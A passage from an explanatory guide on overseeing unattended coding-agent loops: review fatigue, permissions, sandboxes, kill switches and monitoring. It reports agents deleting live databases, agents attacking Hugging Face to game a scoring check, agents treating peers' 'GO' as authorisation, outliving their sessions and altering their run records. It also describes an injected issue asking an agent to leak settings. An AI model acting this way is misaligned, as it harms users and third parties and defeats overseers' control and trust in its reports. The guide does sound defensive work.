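Smaller changes reduce review time only if they contain less code overall. Splitting each of the 40 changes in half would produce 80 nine-minute reviews, or 12 hours of reading. The extra two hours may still be worthwhile, because a change's size and spread affect how many defects reviewers find, according to earlier research that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

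The team can also stop the loops from getting ahead of Dana at all:

```
if 16 pull requests are waiting for review: end as BLOCKED and alert Dana
```

With this line, the loop makes changes no faster than Dana reads them, and it doesn't use tokens on changes that will go stale. Osmani similarly thinks developers can run only as many agents as they can review.

### How closely people read agents' work

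Most studies of review use public pull requests on GitHub and don't distinguish those produced by loops from those a person prompted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61%. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from other agents and 10% only from people.

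The contrast in those numbers largely disappears in projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people. In these projects, about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones received a review from at least one person. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix a style error, compared with 2% on human work. The remaining comments include remarks as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even these figures overstate the amount of scrutiny.

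Other counts of review activity give mixed results. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests, though the average ranged from 0.07 comments for Codex to 2.56 for GitHub's Copilot. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones, yet agents' pull requests merged sooner. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. Extra comments and rounds may reflect careful reviewers or poor code, so none of these counts directly measures how thorough the reviews were.

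Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which matched the share for human work. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with a comparable share of 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

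More changes now get a reviewer, but individual reviewers seem to become less demanding over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, which is consistent with growing queues.

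Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best. Agents may also have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, but the two rise together for any one reviewer. Approvals of human pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found rising approvals but not the expected shift to lower-effort comments. The evidence that reviewers approve more of agents' work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have become careless.

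### Approving one command at a time

Dana reviews a pull request once the change is finished. Permission requests come earlier, and each one requires her to judge a single command before the agent runs it. A long session can produce hundreds of these requests, which Claude Code made by default until August 2026.

Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if the other 3% were the only bad commands, so this figure alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and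 about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who were. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, the decline within a session is a good reason not to rely on Dana's answer to the two-hundredth permission request.

People respond differently to Claude's plans. They reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. A plan usually comes once per task and describes what the agent intends to do, so a developer can judge it without decoding a shell command.

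Experienced users tend to stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

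That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten. They may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports a similar rate in independent data, with users interrupting 3.5–5.2% of Claude Code's turns. Users corrected Claude even more often after a turn finished. When the shop's loop runs at 07:00, nobody is watching to interrupt it, so all correction has to happen afterwards.

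### Code that its owners don't understand

Skimming lets more bugs through and leaves Dana knowing less about the shop's code. The growing gap between what code does and what its owners understand is called comprehension debt. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman, the consultant who criticised Cursor's browser. The term builds on technical debt, which means shortcuts in the code that make later work slower. Developers can find technical debt by reading the code, but they don't notice comprehension debt until they have to repair or change something.

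Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, describes the same loss across a whole team and calls it cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt* (Storey, 2026) draws on Peter Naur's argument that a program is both its source code and a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it.

Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is one anecdote, and she doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, so the problem may not be specific to AI, since hurried teams lost track of their own software long before coding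 agents existed.

Osmani argues that comprehension debt, the gap between what a loop has produced and what its owner understands, grows faster the better the loop runs, unless the owner reads the output. He also warns of cognitive surrender, in which people stop forming a judgment and accept whatever the loop returns. The two can occur separately. A developer might decide that a documentation tool doesn't matter and merge it without understanding it. This adds to comprehension debt, but it isn't cognitive surrender because the developer made a judgment.

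Osmani almost published code he hadn't read. He had asked an agent to study competing projects and prepare changes that would fill the gaps in his own project. He read the agent's research but not its code. When he did look closely, he found that the changes would add a lot of complexity for his users and little benefit.

Few experiments have tested how well programmers understand code they write with LLMs, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants programmed either with or without a coding agent. Both groups then answered questions about their own code and extended it without an agent. Those who had used the agent understood their code less well. Novices who had used it submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it.

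Agent users still extended their code about as accurately as the others. The agents had given them better code to start from, which made up for their weaker understanding. People also understood more when the agent wrote simpler code. A short exercise can't show whether better code would still make up for weaker understanding after a loop has been changing a project for a year, particularly if nobody typed the prompts.

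Weak review could also make reviewers worse at their job over time. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that people build their understanding of a system and their skill as reviewers by reading closely, so a team that skims today is less able to read closely next month. Their sources also describe reviewers who stop reading line by line and check only the overall design. These reviewers may work hard and still lose track of how the code behaves.

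### Can tests and specifications replace understanding?

Ronacher worries about code bases that people can no longer maintain without machines. If loops write, review and patch the code, engineers will treat the software like an organism, observing symptoms, trying a remedy and observing again. They would also need continued access to equally capable models, which a trade restriction or a price rise could take away. Ronacher concedes that engineers already diagnose large distributed systems somewhat like doctors, and that this approach may be fine for some software. But he wants to be able to explain the code he ships without first asking an agent.

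*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who knowingly accepted working code before they could explain it. When the code broke, one of them would give the bug to AI, ask for a fix and rerun the tests. This kept the software working but made the team more dependent on AI without improving its understanding of the code.

The opposing view is that good engineering makes line-by-line understanding unnecessary. Developers rely on compilers and libraries whose code they have never read, because other people have specified and tested how that code behaves. A retired developer who commented on the essay *When Generation Gets Cheap, Judgment Gets Expensive* works this way on a small personal project. One agent writes the code, and an agent from a different vendor tests, approves and merges it. He puts his effort into the requirements document, which is the only source of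 new features, and says that is how he knows what is going on.

Michael Würsch and others, replying to Storey, made the related argument that cognitive debt is a failure of discipline that clear specifications, thorough tests, careful reviews and good documentation should prevent. In *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, Storey (2026) agrees in principle but argues that AI makes it so easy to add code that a system can change faster than its team can absorb, and that documents help only if people keep using them. She also told LeadDev that a team can have clean, well-tested code and still be unable to explain it.

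The case for specifications is strongest when they are nearly complete, as in a port to another programming language, where a team can learn more by comparing the two versions than by reading either. The shop's tests for refunds are far less complete and would miss an email that goes out too early. Tests can spare Dana much of the line-by-line reading, but somebody still has to know what the system should do.

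### Approval, exception and audit

A person can approve an agent's actions before they happen, step in only when something unusual comes up, or audit the work afterwards. The shop can use all three for different tasks.

| Oversight | What the person does | Suitable tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Decides before each action | Rare actions that are hard to undo, such as sending refunds or deleting customer records | People stop reading if there are too many requests |
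| Supervision by exception | Steps in when the loop asks or an alarm goes off | Frequent tasks with a reliable check, such as repairing failed tests | Nobody hears about a mistake that looks like success |
| Audit | Reads a sample of finished work | Numerous changes that are easy to undo, such as documentation | Some damage happens before anyone looks |

Approval works best when requests are rare. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If the shop's rate is similar, asking Dana to approve only those actions would mean about eight requests per thousand actions, few enough to read properly. Because a model's classification can be wrong, the shop should list its own irreversible actions rather than let the agent decide which ones qualify. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes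 to live systems. Osmani watches closely when a task involves logins, security or finance.

Dana supervises by exception when a task ends as BLOCKED. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar arrangement for single tasks, in which the developer stays nearby and relies on evidence from the agent, such as test results, screenshots and steps to reproduce a bug. The shop's loop could attach the same evidence to every pull request Dana has to read.

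But reviewers want more than a passing test. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that few would reject a change just because AI wrote it. Their willingness to review a change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, and testing beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. The team has to name that person, even if an agent writes the explanation. If nobody is named, Dana has to work out why the change exists and whether anyone will maintain it.

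The team can use an audit to estimate how often the loop goes wrong. If Dana reads n randomly chosen changes and finds no bad ones, she can be about 95% confident that the true share of bad changes is below 3/n. Sixty clean changes put the limit at 5%, and 300 put it at 1%. In the plan that sorts by risk, she samples four of the 32 less risky changes each day, so she would reach 60 in 15 working days. The calculation assumes she spots every bad change she reads. The team can test this assumption by occasionally slipping in a change with a known fault, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

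To keep reviewers from approving work out of habit, Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rates compare with the defects found later.

Storey goes further and suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-written change before it ships. With 40 changes a night, that would bring back all ten hours of reading, so a team that adopts her rule has to run fewer loops. Dana could instead pick one merged change a week and explain it to her colleagues without asking an agent. This would take less time and is closer to Storey's other suggestion, regular sessions to rebuild shared understanding. If Dana can't explain the change, the loops should slow down in that part of the shop.

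## What goes wrong when no one is watching, and how permissions limit it

Dana's review can keep a bad change out of the shop's code, but some of an agent's commands take effect long before she reads anything. If an agent deletes the customer table at 07:12, the deletion happens without a pull request that she could reject. The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, meaning the files, services and accounts it can use.

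Instructions are a weak substitute for permissions. The instruction "never touch the live database" is one sentence in a context window that may hold 100,000 tokens of other text, and the model may misread it or give it too little weight. A login that can't open the live database protects the data even if the model ignores the instruction.

### Agents that delete live data

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building. He had ordered a code freeze, but the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's company. The agent had direct access to live data while developing the app. When some of its queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands.

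The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he restored it by hand. After eleven warnings to the agent had failed, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving the tools for undoing changes and adding a mode in which the agent only plans.

A similar accident in 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its hosting company described it. The customer was PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request, the founder, Jeremy Crane, said in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours.

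The agent was supposed to be working in staging, a trial copy of the system. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account at Railway, the hosting company. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that someone who deleted the data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent used deleted it immediately.

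Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The interface asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps copies off site and later recovered everything. Railway has an interest in stressing the recovery, but Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's system made the broadest token the easiest to create. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

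A backup has to be out of the agent's reach, and someone has to check that it works. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cited a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent had wiped a finished season of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", so the agent's role is in dispute. But the programme's director said the backup system had failed, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage.

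Lemkin was using his agent interactively, and the accounts of the PocketOS case don't describe a loop. Even an attentive developer could hardly have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. A loop adds the danger that later runs will keep working with the damaged data until someone notices. An agent that finds an empty database may try to "repair" it, and Lemkin's agent did its damage after seeing empty results.

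### Agents that go too far to reach a goal

The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went much further. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work in isolation.

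METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to OpenAI for six days to study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

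Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that its models had never solved. Many agents had already obtained the secret string through a shortcut, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The software made no such check, so the attack didn't help them.

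In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. A few refused. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. One noted that it had no user to notify, and others reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or raised their concerns on the board.

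The figures for motives and reasoning are less certain than the number of messages. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so it relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which single agents worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its prompts that it was offline. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name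 as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first treated these cases mostly as operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that the system was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the evidence suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

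In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their real-world rate could be quite different.

Such incidents can also begin without a faulty connection. In another test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions when the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

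### What applies to an ordinary loop

These incidents don't mean that the shop's agents are likely to attack anyone. Both companies had told their agents to break into something and had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI's agents also had budgets for days of work, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

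Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Both companies sell agents for such use, so their reassurances deserve some caution. But an agent repairing a refund email has far less reason to attack a server. The PocketOS case is a better guide to what an ordinary agent might do, which is to use whatever access it finds.

Impossible tasks are common in ordinary work, though. One on the shop's list is the slow search, which an agent can't diagnose without production logs. If the loop accepts only a passing test, an agent without the logs has to keep looking for another way to pass. The BLOCKED ending gives it a legitimate way to stop, and OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely. The shop should also give agents a place to report anything dangerous they notice, even if it is unrelated to their task.

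A prompt can also be wrong about where the agent is working. Anthropic's partner believed the tests were offline, and Dana may believe that a certain address leads to the test database long after a colleague has changed it. Ordinary code can check such assumptions before each run:

```
before starting an agent, from inside its environment:
    try to reach an outside website that is not on the allowed list
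    try to open the live database
    if either attempt succeeds: end as ERROR and alert Dana
```

The check takes seconds and would catch the simplest mistake, an open connection that everyone assumes is shut. It can't prove that every route is closed.

### Instructions from strangers

The shop's loop reads the open issues every morning. If customers can file issues, strangers write part of what its agents read. This exposes the loop to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in its source material for instructions.

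A stranger might file an issue called "Refund page is blank" that describes a real bug and then asks any agent reading it to include the shop's settings file in its reply. The model receives the team's instructions and the stranger's text in the same context window, and it can give them the same authority even if the harness labels them. Dana would probably notice such a request, but at 07:00 only the agent reads the issue.

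Many loops are open to this. Most of the loops that Lulla and colleagues confirmed review new pull requests, which outsiders can usually submit. The hourly loop that Anthropic's Claude Code team suggests for a feedback channel runs in auto mode, so it doesn't stop to ask for permission. A private channel is safer than a public issue tracker, but coworkers may still paste customers' messages into it.

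A related failure occurred in the July incident, but the text came from other agents, not an outside attacker. One agent was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its user hadn't asked for that. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI reports that the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and one agent set off an unwanted response by accidentally posting as another.

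OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That should help, but a loop that reads public text needs limits that still work when the model is fooled. The shop can split the job between two agents. One, with no credentials or network access, reads the issue and fills in a short form with the affected page, the expected result and the actual result. The other gets only the form and writes the fix.

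The form could still contain an injected instruction, so the agent that writes the fix shouldn't have access to secrets either. The extra agent costs about 34 cents for ten turns on Opus 5.5, and the form may leave out a detail that would have explained the bug. A simpler rule is to ignore public issues until someone on the team has marked them as safe. This uses no tokens, but an issue filed on Friday evening would normally wait until Monday.

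### Errors that build up over time

A loop can also go wrong so slowly that no single run looks faulty. Outdated instructions stay in place because agents work around them, and defensive patches pile up in the code. Lulla and colleagues cite Cobus Greyling, who maintains a community collection of loop patterns and warns that a loop's written instructions and its state can gradually stop matching.

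The agents in the July incident passed on a false belief through their notes, much as agents do through a bad state file. The agent that set up the main message board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The notes repeated the mistaken claim about the scoring software. The new agent then coordinated hundreds of others in a search for ways around a check that didn't exist. The agents had little chance to discover the mistake because each shut down after submitting its answer.

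Long runs can also distort how an agent interprets evidence. Anthropic showed each tool output from Mythos 5's run to a fresh instance of the model, without the earlier context. The fresh instances were much more likely to read the output as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. The experiment covers a single incident, so it can't show how often this happens, but it is another reason to use a checker with a fresh context.

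Even a low error rate matters when a loop runs every day. Suppose each morning has a 1% chance of adding a false entry to the shop's state file, and nobody removes old entries. After 250 mornings, or about a year of weekdays, the file will contain 2.5 false entries on average, and the chance that it has at least one is

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 92%

If the team rebuilds the file every week from test results and other original records, and each rebuild removes 80% of the false entries, the average never rises above about 0.06. The calculation assumes that errors don't cause further errors, but in practice they often do, which makes an early clean-up more valuable.

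Permissions can also slow drift. The shop's agents need write access to the state file, but not to the instructions that define the loop's goal and limits. If an agent finds an outdated command in those instructions, it can propose a correction in a pull request. The same command may cause problems in the next few runs until Dana reviews the correction, but no agent can gradually change its own job.

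### Sandboxes and credentials

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. In the shop, each agent could work in a container with a copy of the code and a test database of invented customers. The container could connect only to the code host and the registry from which the agent installs software libraries.

Any service that the sandbox can reach is part of its boundary. After the July incident, OpenAI began isolating risky work more strictly and built network controls so that one compromised component doesn't by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal systems. It is also using its models to test these barriers continuously with simulated attacks. The shop can't afford that much testing, so it has good reason to allow very few connections.

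Sandboxes slow the loop in two ways. If a fresh container takes two minutes to start, the shop's eight attempts a morning take 16 minutes longer when they run one after another. An agent may also need something outside the sandbox, such as the payment provider's documentation. The attempt then has to end as BLOCKED, and the task waits until Dana adds the address to the list.

An agent's credentials determine what it can do in the services it reaches. Railway offers tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment such as staging. A token limited to staging could not have deleted PocketOS's live database. But a narrow token achieves little if the agent can also read a more powerful one on the same disk.

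Short-lived credentials help if a token leaks. A permanent token works all 168 hours of the week, but the shop's loop may need access for only an hour on each of five mornings. A token that expires after each session would work for about 3% of the week. Expiry wouldn't have saved PocketOS, though, because an agent can do a lot of damage in nine seconds. A token that expires during a long task also stops the work halfway.

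When Dana lets an agent read the production logs to fix the slow search, that permission should end with the task. Otherwise, the loop's access tends to grow a little each time someone grants a permission to unblock a task.

### Read-only defaults and approvals

The safest default is to let agents read what they need and write only where a mistake is easy to undo. The table gives a possible set of rules for the shop.

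| Action | Rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, test results and approved issues | Allowed | None |
| Edit code on a new branch and open a pull request | Allowed | None |
| Read production logs | Dana grants access for one task | Until Dana answers |
| Send a refund or delete customer records | Dana approves each action | Until Dana answers |
| Change the loop's own permissions, budget or checker | Blocked | A person has to make the change |

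An approval gate works best if the agent never holds the dangerous credential. The agent writes a request, such as "refund €20 for order 4417", and a separate program shows it to Dana. If she approves, the program issues exactly that refund. An agent that could issue refunds itself might ask about one order and then refund another.

The approval also has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. On the July message board, any agent could write "GO". METR describes an agent that announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody answered. In the shop, agents should treat no answer as a refusal. A request that arrives at 07:10 may then wait two hours for Dana, which is acceptable for deleting old records but annoying for a customer who expects a refund.

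Delayed deletion can replace some approvals. The agent marks the data as deleted and continues, but the service keeps a copy for a fixed time. Railway's 48-hour delay would be too short for a shop that closes at weekends, because a deletion at 18:00 on Friday would become final at 18:00 on Sunday, before Dana returned. Her team should ask for at least four days. The delay doesn't help with emails or payments, because the shop can't take back a message that a customer has already read.

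### Automatic permission classifiers

Fixed rules can't cover every command. A permission classifier is a model that checks a proposed action and blocks it if it looks dangerous, without waiting for a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses such classifiers, and OpenAI has a similar system called auto-review.

Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their systems on the summer's incidents. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. OpenAI's auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in a set of runs from the July attack. Both companies sell the products they tested, the tests covered only past cases, and three incidents are far too few to estimate a failure rate. But auto mode would have missed one of the three, which is a good reason not to make a classifier the only barrier between an agent and live data.

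A classifier also blocks some harmless commands. Eight attempts of 50 turns each produce about 400 actions a morning. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them, those four blocks could interrupt up to half of the attempts. An agent can often find another safe way to continue, but persistence also made the July agents dangerous. The loop should therefore end a task as BLOCKED if the agent tries to get around the same refusal twice.

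The shop can save time by applying its fixed rules first. These can immediately allow commands that only read the agent's own copy of the code and block deletions in the live database. The classifier then has to check only what the rules don't cover, such as an unfamiliar script.

### An off switch that works

Greyling's advice includes a kill switch, which Lulla and colleagues describe as a documented way to pause a running loop. Turning off the schedule prevents the next run but may leave the current one going. Ending the current agent doesn't always stop everything it started, either. In the July incident, some agents left scripts that sent information to the others after their own runs had finished.

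Withdrawing credentials can work when nobody knows where all the agents are. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, a week before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. One agent took the loss of access for a temporary fault and decided to wait. But Hugging Face controlled only its own systems, and agents went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's network until 19 July. The shop therefore needs a list of every account its loop can use, so that Dana can shut them all down together:

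```
to stop the loop:
    turn off its schedule and event triggers
    withdraw all its credentials
    end every agent and every program the agents started
    cancel requests that are waiting for approval
    keep the state file and logs
    restart only when the named owner agrees
```

Rules for restarting a run matter as much as rules for stopping it. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage. It fixed the weakness it found, rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The leaders handling the outage hadn't known about the earlier board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the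 alarm is false.

Dana can test the switch by starting a harmless task that writes a line to a file every ten seconds, then stopping the loop. If new lines keep appearing or an old token still works, the switch has failed. The drill may take half an hour of the loop's time. In a false alarm, the shop would lose at most a morning of automatic fixes. By contrast, OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research from pausing and rebuilding after the real incident.

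### From reporting to acting unattended

Greyling grades loops from L0 to L3. At L0 the team has only documented what the loop is for. At L1 the loop reports what it finds but changes nothing. At L3 it acts unattended, which he recommends only once its checker has proved reliable. The table applies these levels to a test that fails overnight in the shop, and includes a step between L1 and L3 that suits Dana's team. The times in the table are assumptions.

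| Stage | What the loop does | When the fix goes live |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing yet; the team writes down its goal, limits and owner | When Dana finds and fixes the problem |
| L1 | Reports the failure and its likely cause at 07:10 | 11:00, after Dana writes the fix |
| In between | Opens a pull request at 07:30 | 09:30, after Dana reviews it |
| L3 | Merges the fix itself | 07:35 |

In this example, letting the loop write fixes saves Dana an hour and a half, and letting it merge them saves nearly two more hours. The second gain matters little if few customers shop before 09:30. It would matter much more to a team whose service fails at 02:00, but nobody on that team would be awake to notice a bad fix.

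The shop's loop isn't ready for L3. Over 20 mornings it opened 80 pull requests that had passed its checks, and the team kept only 60. At L3 the other 20 would have gone live too. Even with a better checker, Dana would need to see 300 clean changes in a row to be fairly sure that fewer than 1% are bad. At four changes a morning, that would take 15 weeks, and the count should start again whenever the team changes the model or the checker.

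Nobody has tested whether loops that move through these stages cause less harm. Lulla and colleagues note that Greyling's collection builds on Osmani's posts. Osmani likewise advises teams to raise an agent's autonomy only as far as they can verify its work at an acceptable cost. The shop can apply this advice to each type of task separately. Documentation corrections might reach L3 within a month, while changes to refunds stay with Dana permanently.

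Each stage should have its own credentials. An L1 loop needs only a read-only token. If the loop's instructions are to report but its token can also merge changes, a single misunderstood instruction can move it from L1 to L3.

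## Monitoring agents that run around the clock

Suppose the shop keeps its morning loop and adds a second one that runs day and night, starting an agent to find the cause whenever customers start getting error pages. Permissions rule out the worst accidents, but an agent can still do harm with access it needs for its job. For example, it could send one customer the same email fifteen times at 02:00, when nobody on the team is awake to notice.

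A monitor is a person or system that watches what agents do as they run and can raise an alarm or stop them. A checker examines only the result, so it would miss an agent that read customer records it had no reason to open and then produced a correct fix that passed every test.

### What the log has to contain

A monitor can work only with what the harness records, and so can Dana if she has to reconstruct a run the next day. This is part of a record from the night loop:

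```
run            4127, 3 December, 02:11
trigger        website alert: product images missing
instructions   night loop, version 14
agent          night-3, started by the loop
model          Claude Opus 5.5, harness version 2.8
02:12:40       listed the files in /images       result: 0 files
02:14:07       tried to open payment-login       result: REFUSED
changes        none
checks         none yet
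spending       $0.21 after 5 turns
```

The instructions and the model need version numbers because the team may have changed either one by the time anyone investigates. Running the agent again can't replace a log, since the agent may act differently the second time. If another agent had started night-3, the record would also need that agent's name so that Dana could trace a bad instruction to its source.

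The harness should write this log where the agents can't change it. OpenAI reported that agents running GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter their own run records, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The harness should also assign the agents' names to keep agents from posting as one another, as happened in the July 2026 incident.

A log takes little storage if it keeps each piece of text only once. A 50-turn run produces about 120,000 tokens of text, roughly half a megabyte, so eight runs a morning add up to about one gigabyte a year. Saving every full request to the model would take almost 29 times as much space, because each request repeats the earlier ones.

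Logs can contain passwords and customer data, so the harness should mask these and the team should eventually delete old records. Deleting them after thirty days would be too soon, because warning signs can appear more than a month before an attack. A team at OpenAI saw signs of an earlier message board in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### From an alert to a decision

The refused request at 02:14 could lead to the following steps:

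1. At 02:14:08, a rule finds that `payment-login` is not on the list of files for this task and raises an alert.
2. The harness pauses the run immediately. It gives the agent no more turns and withdraws its credentials, but leaves its files as they are.
3. By 02:15, a second model has read the transcript and written a summary. The agent found the image folder empty, guessed that the images were on a paid service and went looking for a login.
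4. The software sends the summary to Dana's phone, together with the original log lines in case the summary is wrong.
5. Dana decides whether to resume the run, end it or shut down the whole loop, and the software records her decision and her reason.

Dana ends the run. In the morning she adds the location of the images to the instructions.

Dana could have slept through this alert, because the pause had already removed the danger. The software needs to wake someone only if waiting would make things worse, for example if the agent has left a program running, or if the shop's checkout is down and the agent repairing it is paused. The person on call must be able to use the off switch without asking anyone else. If Dana doesn't answer within ten minutes, the software should call a colleague, and if nobody answers, the run stays paused.

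Having someone watch a screen around the clock takes at least 4.2 people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works 40. The shop can't afford that. Five people could each be on call one week in five, but they will start ignoring the phone if it rings three times a night. Night alerts therefore need a stricter threshold than daytime ones. If nobody can be on call, the night loop should be limited to reporting what it finds.

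People are also too slow to prevent some kinds of damage, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitoring that can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. A deletion that fast calls for an automated safeguard.

Waiting for a monitor's verdict also slows the agent down. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a monitor based on the model Qwen3.8-27B took 33.1 seconds per verdict when it handled one request at a time. Waiting for 50 verdicts would add almost 28 minutes to a run. The shop could make agents wait before a few risky actions, such as sending emails, and have the monitor read everything else afterwards.

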